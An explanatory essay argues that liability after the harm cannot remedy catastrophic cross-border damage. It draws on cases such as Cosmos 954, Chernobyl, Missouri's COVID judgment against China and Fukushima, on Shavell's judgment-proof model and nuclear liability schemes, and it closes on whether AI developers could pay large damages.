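# Why liability after the harm cannot reach catastrophic and global damage across borders

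## What liability across borders requires, and the argument that it fails

Liability is a legal duty to remedy harm done to someone else. It works most simply inside one country, where the injurer, the victim and the court are all under the same law. Transboundary harm is damage that a dangerous activity in one country does to people, property or land in another. The source state is the country where the activity takes place, or the one that controls it. Smelter fumes, spilled oil and falling satellites have all caused such harm, and states have developed law on who must pay whom for it.

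Nearly all of that law is ex post, meaning that the duty to pay arises only once the harm has happened. Ex ante compensation is money people receive because someone exposes them to a risk, whether or not harm follows. Suppose a plant has one chance in a thousand each year of doing $10 billion of damage to the country next door. Under ex post liability, its owner pays nothing unless the accident happens, and then owes $10 billion. Ex ante compensation would be, on the simplest calculation, $10 million every year (the loss multiplied by its probability), and the neighbours would keep the money even if the plant never had an accident. On average the two sums are equal, provided the neighbours can collect the $10 billion.

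Liability has two jobs. It repairs the victim, who would otherwise bear the loss, and it deters the injurer, who takes more care when carelessness is expensive. The book chapter *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* describes deterrence as a comparison of costs: operators take care when the compensation they would otherwise owe costs them more than the care does. The owner of the plant above faces an expected bill of $10 million a year, so a safety system that removes the risk for $6 million a year is worth buying. Without liability it would be a pure expense. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) count this incentive among their aims, although the commentary cautions that its effect on operators is an assumption that may not always hold. (The Commission is a United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international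 law.)

### Lawsuits, wrongful acts and lawful hazards

Victims can sue the company themselves in a national court. After the supertanker *Amoco Cadiz* was wrecked off Brittany in March 1978, French local authorities, businesses and the French state sued in the United States. The defendants were the ship's owner and the owner's parent company, and no state was among them. According to the International Law Commission, the litigation lasted 13 years. An American court ordered the Amoco Oil Corporation to pay $85.2 million, but refused compensation for the shore life the oil had killed because nobody owned those animals and so nobody had standing to claim for them.

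A claim by one state against another usually rests on state responsibility, the duties a state incurs by breaking international law. For cross-border damage, the relevant law is the no-harm rule, which forbids a state to use its territory, or let others use it, in ways that cause serious injury in another state. The rule goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, over fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged cropland in Washington State. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) shows that the arbitrators found no earlier international decision that fitted the case and borrowed mainly from US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. They required the injury to be serious and the evidence for it to be "clear and convincing". The Corfu Channel case of 1949 concerned British ships damaged by mines of which Albania had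 given no warning. In that case, the International Court of Justice added that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of others.

The rule requires a source state to take care. According to the International Law Commission, a state must authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their effects across the border and monitor them. A state that has done all this has broken no rule if an accident still happens.

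A state that has broken the rule owes full reparation. The standard statement of this principle comes from the 1928 Factory at Chorzów case, about a factory in Upper Silesia that Poland had taken from its German owners. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the ..." and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it. The state must return what it took or pay the equivalent, and pay damages for any remaining loss.

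The Commission wrote this standard into its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under article 31, a state must make full reparation for the injury, material or moral, that its wrongful act has caused. Under article 36, it must pay for any damage that can be assessed financially, including proven loss of profits, to the extent that restitution has not made it good. Neither article caps the amount, though states have limits on what they can pay. Vidigal and Forrest (2024), in *Part Two, Chapters I and II of the ARSIWA*, report that courts treat these articles as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their settled practice. They also report that courts require a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrong and the injury.

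Awards of compensation between states are rare. Paparinskis, in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2024), counts only one by the International Court of Justice in the twentieth century, in the Corfu Channel case. Since 2001 the court has decided compensation in three more cases, one of them about environmental damage.

State responsibility does not cover accidents that happen although everyone took proper care. International liability would cover them, because it is a duty to make good cross-border harm caused by a lawful activity. Walton, in *Duties Owed* (2017), argues that customary law already contains such a duty. On this view, the duty arises from the harm, without any breach, provided that the harm exceeds what states normally tolerate and that the activity caused it. However, according to the chapter on the *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International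 Liability*, many states opposed strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for themselves, which pushed the law towards making operators pay, with insurance and compensation funds behind them.

The Commission's 2006 principles are the main product of that shift. They cover lawful activities that carry either a high probability of significant cross-border harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. Under them, the source state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other financial security. In appropriate cases, the state should also set up an industry-wide fund, and if these measures fall short, it should ensure that more money is available. The state need not use its own money, and the principles are not binding.

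Their standard of payment is also weaker than the Chorzów one. Victims should receive "prompt and adequate compensation", and the International Law Commission explains that a sum below the full loss can be adequate if it is neither arbitrary nor grossly disproportionate to the damage. But the *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* chapter points out that an award cannot count as adequate if the debtor cannot or will not pay it.

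### A claim that succeeded: Cosmos 954

According to the Commission, outer space is the only field in which states have generally accepted liability of their own. Under the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects, a state that launches an object is "absolutely liable" for damage it does on the ground, so a claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless.

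On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor fuelled with enriched uranium, broke up over Canada and scattered debris across parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim, published by the Japanese space agency JAXA in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), gives the details. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so. Canada's armed forces and its Atomic Energy Control Board searched for the debris and cleared it in two phases.

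| Phase of the operation | Spent (C$) | Claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Total | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

The gap between the columns results from what Canada chose to claim. Schwartz and Berlin explain that it claimed only incremental costs, those beyond what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. It also left out interest and the cost of American help.

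Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property under the Convention. It also argued, under general international law, that the satellite's entry alone had violated Canadian sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin thought a claim for trespass alone was extremely weak. No tribunal ruled on either argument, because the two governments settled after three rounds of talks in 1980. In the protocol of 2 April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement" (Government of Canada, 1981).

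That is just under half of the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent, and it came with no express admission of liability. Canada had reserved the right to claim again for damage that might appear later, but the protocol covered all matters connected with the satellite, so the settlement ruled out those claims too. This was therefore "adequate" repair, some way short of wiping out all the consequences. It is still about the best precedent there is. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, a short guide to the treaty, notes that up to 2005 states had applied the treaty's liability rules only this once.

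The claim succeeded because of four conditions that nobody at the time had reason to mention. First, Canada could identify the source. The Soviet Union had notified the United Nations of the launch, one fragment bore Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives confirmed where the debris had come from. Second, the Soviet Union could easily afford C$3 million. Third, Canada still had a working government that could send out search teams, keep accounts and press its case for three years. Fourth, the two sides were able to negotiate a settlement, and the Convention provided for a claims commission if the talks broke down.

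The last requirement is that the harm leave intact the wealth needed to pay for it. This is separate from having a payer with means, because a payer who was rich before a disaster may be poor as a result of it. In this case, almost all the relevant wealth was untouched. Most of the debris lay along a strip running north-east from Great Slave Lake, and it did not disrupt the economy of the Soviet Union, which eventually paid, or of Canada, which advanced the money in the meantime. The United States could spare about three million dollars' worth of expertise and equipment without making repayment a condition.

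### The argument in numbered steps

The argument that ex post liability cannot deal with the worst harms starts from those requirements.

1. Liability repairs victims or deters injurers only if, after the harm, there is a known source, a payer with means, a living claimant, a forum or negotiation that works, and wealth that the harm has not touched.
2. Some transboundary harms remove at least one of these conditions, through their size, through the destruction of institutions, or through their universality.
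3. Those who impose the risk of such harms on other people owe those people compensation.
4. Where nobody can pay compensation after the harm, those who owe it must give it beforehand.

Conclusion: those who impose such risks owe the people they expose compensation in ex ante form.

Premise 1 covers both jobs of liability, repair and deterrence. Repair fails after the disaster, when the victim cannot collect payment, but deterrence fails years earlier, when the operator decides how much to spend on safety. If the owner of the plant in the earlier example can foresee that no one will be able to collect the $10 billion, the owner can ignore the expected bill of $10 million a year and loses the reason to spend $6 million on the safety system.

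The three routes in premise 2 are easiest to see by changing the facts of Cosmos 954. Suppose the clean-up had cost more than the Soviet state could raise. Canada would have had a sound claim against a known debtor but would still have gone largely unpaid, solely because of the size of the loss. Or suppose the accident had brought down the Canadian government, killed most of the people with a claim, and destroyed any tribunal that might have heard them. Then even a rich and willing debtor would have had nobody to settle with. In the third case, universality, the contamination reaches every country at once, including the Soviet Union. Every possible payer is then also a victim, so payments between them redistribute the loss without reducing it. The lack of a treaty, as after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, is a different kind of failure, because states can write one.

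Premise 3 is a moral claim, and it goes further than the law described so far. The no-harm rule requires a source state to manage a risk, and the 2006 principles require no one to pay until damage has occurred. In the *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* chapter, the liability annex to the Antarctic environmental protocol comes closest to an exception. It counts an accident that "imminently threatens" significant harm as an environmental emergency, so duties can begin before any damage, but only after an accident. Under Premise 3, exposing others to a risk would itself create a debt, even in years when nothing goes wrong. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, who write on policy for advanced AI, propose a cautious version, the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policy should consider payments for such exposure.

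Premise 4 requires the operator to pay that debt rather than just set money aside for it. Money earmarked in the operator's own accounts must still be collected after the harm, under all the conditions of premise 1. The compensation might take the form of regular payments or a share in the gains from the risky activity. A prepaid fund, which collects money before any harm occurs from those who create a risk, is a mixed case because it may still hold that money until there are victims to pay.

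The conclusion needs both premise 2, which is practical, and premise 3, which is moral. If premise 3 were false, the victims of the largest disasters would still go unpaid, but nobody would owe them anything in advance. If premise 3 held but premise 2 did not, the source state could wait to see whether the harm occurred and then pay its debt through ordinary liability.

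## Failures that a better treaty could repair

Many of the cases usually cited for premise 2 do not establish it, because the claims failed for lack of an agreement between states that would have allowed them to succeed. A failure is contingent if states could fix it by changing the law, even if the harm stayed the same. A failure is structural if it comes from the harm itself and no legal reform could fix it, as when the money to cover the damage does not exist or the claimant is dead.

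Liability can fail for several contingent reasons. There may be no treaty that makes anyone liable for the activity. There may be a rule but no court to apply it, since the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between two states only if both have consented. Sovereign immunity, which protects a state from judgment in another country's courts and its property from seizure there, may block a suit in a national court. A government with a good claim may also prefer not to bring it. All of these failures leave victims unpaid, but they are not reasons to pay people before the harm, because a better treaty would repair them.

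### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Britain restricted the sale of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms, which held more than 4 million animals, and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. West Germany compensated its own farmers and traders with several hundred million Deutschmarks, on the order of $200 million. The Soviet Union paid for none of this. Britain reserved its right to claim, but neither it nor any other affected government brought a claim.

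Two treaties on nuclear liability already existed. Most of Western Europe belonged to the Paris Convention of 1960. The Vienna Convention of 1963 was open to the whole world, but only about ten states had joined. Both make the operator of a reactor liable without proof of fault, up to a ceiling, and send claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Soviet Union had joined neither, so a claimant government had to rely on the no-harm rule and prove that the Soviet authorities had failed to take proper care. It had no court in which to do so, because the Soviet Union had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Much of the loss also came from governments' own precautions, such as food bans, and lawyers could dispute whether the cost of these counted as damage.

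All this explains why a claim would have been hard to win. It does not explain why nobody tried. Canada had no court ruling on Cosmos 954 either, and it got its C$3 million by negotiating. The likeliest explanation is political. Several of the states with good claims ran reactors of their own, and a precedent that states pay for fallout abroad would have bound them too. They also wanted Soviet cooperation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes governments and nuclear bodies trying to rebuild public confidence in atomic power, mainly through new rules on safety. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

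The speed of those new rules is good evidence that the earlier gaps were avoidable. In the 1960s, states gave up on a treaty about emergency assistance because they thought it was unattainable. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, they settled for advisory guidelines. After Chernobyl, they negotiated two binding conventions in four months, one on notifying other states of an accident and one on emergency assistance.

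The liability rules took longer to change. In 1988 a joint protocol linked the Paris and Vienna conventions, so that victims in a country belonging to one could claim under the other. That would not have helped anyone in 1986, because the Soviet Union belonged to neither. Ukraine joined the Vienna Convention in 1996 and Russia in 2005. In 1997 states amended that convention to raise the operator's minimum liability, cover environmental restoration and preventive measures, and give people 30 years to claim for personal injury. A second 1997 treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, adds public money from its member states when the operator's share runs out.

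If all of Europe, including the Soviet Union, had been bound by the 1997 rules in 1986, a Welsh sheep farmer could have sued Chernobyl's operator in a Soviet court without proving negligence. The Vienna Convention would have prevented the operator from claiming immunity, except against the seizure of property. West Germany's bill was small relative to the Soviet economy, so politics, rather than the size of the damage, explains why the Soviet Union did not pay for the harm in Western Europe.

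Belarus, which is much nearer the plant, was a Soviet republic in 1986 and so had no international claim. It later estimated its losses over 30 years at $235 billion, more than Russia's entire output in 1999. If Belarus had been independent at the time of the accident, it would have had a claim, but no treaty could have made that claim collectable in full. The Soviet Union, which would have owed the money, dissolved within six years of the accident. Chernobyl therefore does show a structural failure of liability, although a contingent failure obscures it. The evidence for the structural failure is the damage in Belarus, rather than the unpaid losses of farmers in Western Europe.

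### Missouri's judgment against China

In April 2020 the state of Missouri sued the People's Republic of China, its Communist Party, three national ministries and commissions, the governments of Hubei and Wuhan, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The state accused them of concealing the COVID-19 outbreak and hoarding masks and other protective equipment.

Immunity was the first obstacle. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act bars suits against foreign states in American courts unless an exception applies. One exception covers torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, but the lecture *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* (2025) explains that it applies only when the "entire tort", both conduct and injury, takes place in the United States. Transboundary harm cannot meet that condition because the conduct, by definition, takes place in another country.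 The district court in *Missouri ex rel Schmitt v PRC* (2022) therefore held that it had no power to decide the merits.

In 2024 an appeals court revived one part of the case, holding that cornering the market in masks was commercial activity, for which the statute allows suits against a state. *The Chinese lawsuit against Missouri*, a lawyer's commentary, argues instead that immunity should have barred the whole suit. None of the defendants appeared, and on 7 March 2025 Judge Stephen Limbaugh entered a default judgment for $24,488,825,457 in *Missouri v PRC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2025).

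The award is for hoarding, so the claim did not depend on where the virus came from, a question on which Limbaugh recorded that American agencies disagree. Missouri's expert had estimated that the state would lose a little over $8 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, and antitrust law triples actual damages. The Associated Press' *Missouri seeks federal help in pressing China for $25 billion* (2025) reports interest of 3.91%, which adds nearly $1 billion a year. The *U.S. Covid Lawsuits* lecture calls the estimates "extremely speculative", and the court accepted them only because nobody appeared to contest them. When the Chinese Academy of Sciences hired a lawyer in a parallel suit by Mississippi, the state promptly dropped its claims against the Academy.

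A second immunity protects property, and it is harder to get past than the first. *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) sets out what Missouri would have to show before it could seize anything:

- The defendants themselves must own the asset. A farm owned by some other Chinese company is out of reach.
- If the owner is the Chinese state or one of its local governments, the asset must have served the commercial activity behind the claim, which here means the hoarding of protective equipment.

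Few, if any, buildings or bank accounts in America seem to meet the second condition. The rule is looser for the Institute and the Academy, which count as state agencies, but their property can be seized only if they do business in the United States. Missouri also served its lawsuit on them by email, which was probably invalid.

In November 2025 the Missouri Attorney General's Office sent the papers for formal delivery of the judgment through the State Department. The office named only six of the nine defendants, leaving out the Party, the Institute and the Academy. After delivery, Missouri must wait a reasonable time and get the court's permission before it can seize anything. China had flatly rejected the judgment (Newsday, 2025), but on 31 August 2026 Hubei province and the Academy, through the American law firm White & Case, asked the court to set it aside. They argued that the court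 had no authority over them and that Missouri had no evidence that any defendant had broken a contract to ship equipment to America. Missouri replied that the challenge came too late. The fullest account of the challenge is *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. By early November 2026 Missouri had announced no seizure.

China has enough money to pay Missouri's award. At the hearing in its own case, Mississippi alleged that China held $768.6 billion in US Treasury securities, and Missouri's award is about 3% of that. Legislatures and governments can change immunity. Members of Congress have proposed exceptions for COVID claims, though none has passed, and two Chinese airlines waived their immunity as a condition of flying to the United States.

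States keep the rule because they benefit from it. Chimène Keitner, a professor of international law quoted by the Salina Post (2025), points out that it also protects American government property abroad. Missouri could now benefit from that protection. A court in Wuhan has accepted a defamation suit against the state and its current and former attorneys general. The Chinese side reportedly seeks 356.44 billion yuan, about $53 billion (The Straits Times, *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri*, 2026). *China's Covid Countersuit* expects that immunity will do little to stop the suit but may do much to stop China from collecting.

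Lifting immunity might get Missouri paid without getting everyone in its position paid, because the combined claims could exceed the assets available to pay them. Missouri's loss before tripling is about $1,300 per resident. If every American state proved the same loss per head, the total would be roughly $440 billion, or $1.3 trillion once tripled, which is well above China's alleged Treasury holdings. Claims from the rest of the world would add to that, and China suffered from the pandemic too. The evidence behind the $1,300 is untested, so the total is only an illustration.

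### The case for building remedies after harm

If most failures are contingent, the natural response is to repair the law. Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics makes that case for AI in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). She argues that people working on AI governance have concentrated on prevention, through risk ratings, audits and safeguards, and have neglected what happens to victims afterwards. This preventive work, which she calls "ex ante", is regulation and compensates nobody. She also argues that some harms appear only once a system is in use, and that nobody knows their probability or severity.

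Compensation in advance is hard to set for most AI risks because nobody knows the size of the loss or its probability. The yearly payment in the earlier plant example depended on knowing both. After an accident, the loss at least can be measured. A supporter of ex post liability can fairly argue that it is better to design a good way of paying for actual losses than to negotiate payments for losses that may never happen.

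Tran looks for designs in four fields. The design that best avoids contingent failures is the no-fault programme that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. It paid without proof of fault, even in war zones and countries with weak courts, so claimants did not need to find a defendant who would submit to a judge. Civil nuclear power offers layered cover, in which the operator's insurer pays first, then the state, then a group of states. It also offers channelling, which directs every claim to the operator. Tran's example from finance is the International Monetary Fund, which shows that states can pool resources quickly in a crisis. Environmental harm is mostly a warning, since damage that builds up slowly gives each government a reason to leave the cost to others.

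She recommends combining strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and risk-sharing between states, but proposes no particular institution. She also acknowledges several difficulties. Making one party answer for everything may be close to infeasible, because the firm that deploys an AI system may be a start-up using someone else's model, whereas a reactor operator is a large company with money. Vaccines are a public good in a way that most commercial AI is not, and a state-backed fund could leave the profits with companies and the losses with taxpayers. Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement less likely.

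The table shows how far such a scheme could reach. The harms are Tran's examples, and the other two columns apply the conditions of premise 1 to them.

| Harm | Main obstacle to payment | Could a pooled scheme pay? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely links an Australian mayor to a bribery scandal | Which country's court and law apply | Yes |
| A medical chatbot built on a foreign model gives dangerous advice | Who in the supply chain is responsible | Yes, without proof of fault |
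| An automated failure sets off a market crash or disables infrastructure in several countries | Losses may exceed the fund | In part |
| AI gradually degrades public knowledge | No clear victim, date or sum | Hardly |
| An AI-assisted command system starts a nuclear war | Fund, courts and claimants may be gone | No |

The first two rows probably cover most of the AI claims that people will bring, and for those Tran's approach looks better than payment in advance. For the worst cases, she says only that the consequences would exceed the capacities of any single state. Pooling is a sensible answer to that if the loss is smaller than the pool and the other members can still contribute, but it does not address the last row.

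### Telling the two kinds apart

A failure is contingent if victims of the same harm would be paid once every state accepted a court's jurisdiction, gave up immunity from seizure, and accepted a rule making the operator or the state liable even for blameless accidents. The last two conditions are needed because jurisdiction alone does not ensure payment. Missouri found a court with jurisdiction over one of its claims and still could not collect, and jurisdiction would not help the victims of a blameless accident unless some rule made the operator or the state liable.

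Under a better treaty, West Germany's farmers could easily collect. Missouri could also collect if its evidence held up in a contested trial. If the evidence did not hold up, Missouri would lose on the facts, which would not show that liability had failed. If Belarus's losses had occurred across a border, Belarus would win its case, but the debtor would not have the money to pay.

If some states never accept such a court, a failure that a treaty could repair may last as long as a structural one, and the difference will not matter to victims. But the same refusal also obstructs compensation in advance. A government that will not let a court order it to pay for damage already done is unlikely to volunteer payment for damage that it can still say will never happen. Where another country has leverage, as the United States had over the airlines, it could demand a waiver of immunity as readily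 as a payment up front. Political obstruction is therefore no reason to prefer compensation in advance to liability after the harm, and the argument for it has to rest on losses like the Belarusian one.

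## When companies and insurers cannot pay

After an industrial disaster, a company is usually the first to owe damages, and it can pay no more than it owns. An injurer is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Even a large company is judgment-proof if it could cause a loss larger than its assets.

### Why damages nobody can pay do not deter

The standard analysis comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models an injurer who can make an accident less likely by taking more care. Let x be the cost of the care, p(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises), H the harm an accident would do, and A the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

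x + p(x) · H

Under strict liability, an injurer who looks only at average outcomes minimises something else:

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

Here min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. Once the harm exceeds the injurer's assets, the injurer disregards any further harm. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that would create $100,000 of liability the same as one that would create $30,000.

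Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $1,000 billion of harm. Spending $1 billion a year on safety would cut the chance to 0.5%.

| | Everyone together | The company alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1,000 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 1% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 0.5% | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
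| Saving from the safety spending | $5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Saving minus the $1 billion cost | $4 billion gain | $0.75 billion loss |

The company does not spend the money, because it would need assets of $200 billion before the measure paid for itself. It underspends on other precautions for the same reason. A company adds precautions until the last dollar of care saves it only a dollar of expected liability. Since this company's assets are a twentieth of the harm, it stops when another dollar would still save other people about $20. It may also take up activities it should have avoided. Shavell's example is a utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because the utility has only $100 million to lose.

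A negligence rule, under which the injurer pays only if it took too little care, deters somewhat better. If a court would treat the $1 billion as proper care, a company that spends it owes nothing, while a company that does not has a 1% chance of losing everything it owns. Spending is then worthwhile for any company with more than $100 billion, instead of $200 billion under strict liability. Cross-border law, however, has moved towards strict liability. Negligence also has this advantage only if courts know what proper care is, which is hard to judge with a new technology, and it leaves the victims of careful injurers with nothing.

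The model treats care as effort, but most safety measures cost money. The economist Randolph Beard pointed out that this makes care slightly cheaper for a company that may go bankrupt, because in bankruptcy it would have lost the money anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) agrees with Shavell that the effect matters little for rare disasters. At a 1% chance of an accident, the discount on a dollar of care is about one cent. The paper also reports strong evidence from environmental liability that the judgment-proof problem is real. A study it cites, by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, found that small firms multiplied in hazardous industries as liability for long-term harm grew, which suggests that companies were moving dangerous work to firms with few assets to seize.

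A judgment-proof injurer has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. A company that is indifferent to risk buys no cover. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory, and it works if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Full cover for the company in the example would cost about $10 billion a year, or $5 billion with the safety measure in place, so the company would adopt the measure. If the insurer cannot tell whether the measure is in place, it charges the same either way, and the company has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) adds that such requirements can shut people with few assets out of activities that they ought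 to be free to take up.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) concludes that regulators should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. One of the four considerations it lists is the injurer's inability to pay. The others are who knows more about the risk, the chance that nobody sues, and administrative costs. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because regulators do not know enough about the risk and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

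That is a valid objection to using the judgment-proof problem to argue for ex ante compensation. A safety inspector can make the company spend the $1 billion without anyone receiving a payment. But inspection does nothing for people hurt in the accidents it fails to prevent, so the objection applies to the argument about deterrence but not to the argument about repairing harm.

### How nuclear law divides the bill

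States have dealt with this problem most thoroughly for nuclear power. The treaties channel strict liability to the operator, usually up to a cap, and require insurance or other security. Several regimes also provide money from other sources for damage above the cap. Most of the minimum amounts in the table come from WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from the nuclear transport industry. An SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and 300 million SDRs are worth a little over $400 million.

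| Regime | First layer | Money above it |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention with its Brussels supplement | €700 million from the operator | The operator's state, up to €1.2 billion; then all members jointly, up to €1.5 billion |
| Vienna Convention of 1963 | $5 million, at the dollar's 1963 gold value | None required |
| Vienna Convention as revised in 1997 | 300 million SDR | None required |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | 300 million SDR, guaranteed by the operator's state | A shared fund from all members |
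| US Price-Anderson Act | $500 million of insurance for each site | About $15.8 billion from all reactor owners; then whatever Congress decides |

The European sums took effect on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). Members of the Brussels scheme pay into its top layer by a formula that gives 65% weight to installed nuclear capacity and 35% to national income, as the agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* sets out. The IAEA explains that half of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation's shared fund is reserved for damage outside the country where the accident happened. For an accident in the United States, the whole fund would currently total only about $57 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance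 and Disaster Relief*.

The American scheme is by far the largest, but most of its money is collected only after an accident. Each site buys $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. If damage exceeds that amount, every reactor owner in the country owes up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the insurance and owners' payments total about $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. At that rate, owners would take more than six years to pay the full amount. Congress would have to approve any payment above $16.3 billion, and the act does not specify a source for it.

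The scheme worked well for the small accident at Three Mile Island. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has required money from the second layer.

A cap on liability reduces care in the same way as a lack of assets, because the cap replaces the operator's assets, A, in Shavell's formula. If liability is capped at €700 million, it gives an operator worth €20 billion the same incentive to take care as one worth €700 million. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act therefore call its cap a subsidy. Supporters reply that victims are assured of payment, probably sooner than through an ordinary lawsuit. Both seem to be right. Nuclear law gives up some deterrence in exchange for assured funds, and relies on safety regulators to provide the rest of the deterrence.

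### Fukushima

Japan is one of the few countries, along with Germany and Switzerland, where nuclear operators' liability is unlimited, according to WNTI. So when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed compensation for all the damage. Japanese law excuses operators after exceptional natural disasters, but the government declined to apply that exception.

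The law had required TEPCO to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for the site, then about $1.5 billion. Private nuclear insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so this money came from an indemnity contract with the state. By 2025 TEPCO had paid about ¥11 trillion in compensation, roughly ninety times the required cover. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the damage to the public above $90 billion. In the United States, liability for the same accident, with three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion, about half that damage estimate.

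TEPCO could not have paid ¥11 trillion from its own resources. In September 2011 the government set up a public fund, backed by government bonds, that gave the company money to keep paying claims. In July 2012 it also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO's capital and took a majority of the votes. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities are repaying the fund through yearly charges, much of which households pay through their electricity bills, and taxpayers cover the interest. Victims received far more than the insurance would have paid them because the state kept TEPCO in business.

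Unlimited liability also did little to make TEPCO take precautions. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, but managers put off building defences against it while they sought a second opinion. The managers doubted the estimate, so the delay does not show that limited assets made them careless.

Nearly all the people who received this money were Japanese, and a government has obvious reasons to rescue a company that owes money to voters and supplies electricity to the capital. Foreign claimants could not count on the same treatment. Without the rescue, the claimants would have been creditors of a bankrupt utility and would have had no prospect of full payment, even though they were legally entitled to it.

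### Could an AI developer pay?

Trout tries to work out whether each of the main AI companies would be insolvent if it suddenly owed about $20 billion. He chose that figure because it seems to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one customer. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a large claim. Each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not, because their main assets are software, know-how and staff, who can leave. Trout thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, would probably also be unable to pay unless it could raise money from investors who had not been scared off. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but had lost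 a reported $5 billion in 2024, and he could not say whether its backers would rescue it or withdraw. He thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay, partly because Elon Musk backed it. That reasoning is doubtful, since shareholders do not owe their company's debts and Musk would have had to choose to pay them.

Trout concludes that inability to pay damages is not the main reason AI companies take too little care. He says this surprised him, since he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The race for market share, the temptation to let a rival pay for safety research that everyone can then copy, and the overconfidence of founders seem to him to be stronger pressures.

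The thought experiment is persuasive about $20 billion. It says little about the disasters that premise 2 is concerned with, because Trout took his figure from what insurers can pay and not from what an AI accident might cost. A company that can absorb $20 billion may be hopelessly insolvent at $1,000 billion. Trout himself treats truly existential risks as uninsurable and leaves them out of the test. (He also works for a company that sells AI insurance, which he says did not fund the research, and his paper ends by recommending compulsory insurance against catastrophes through one specialised insurer.)

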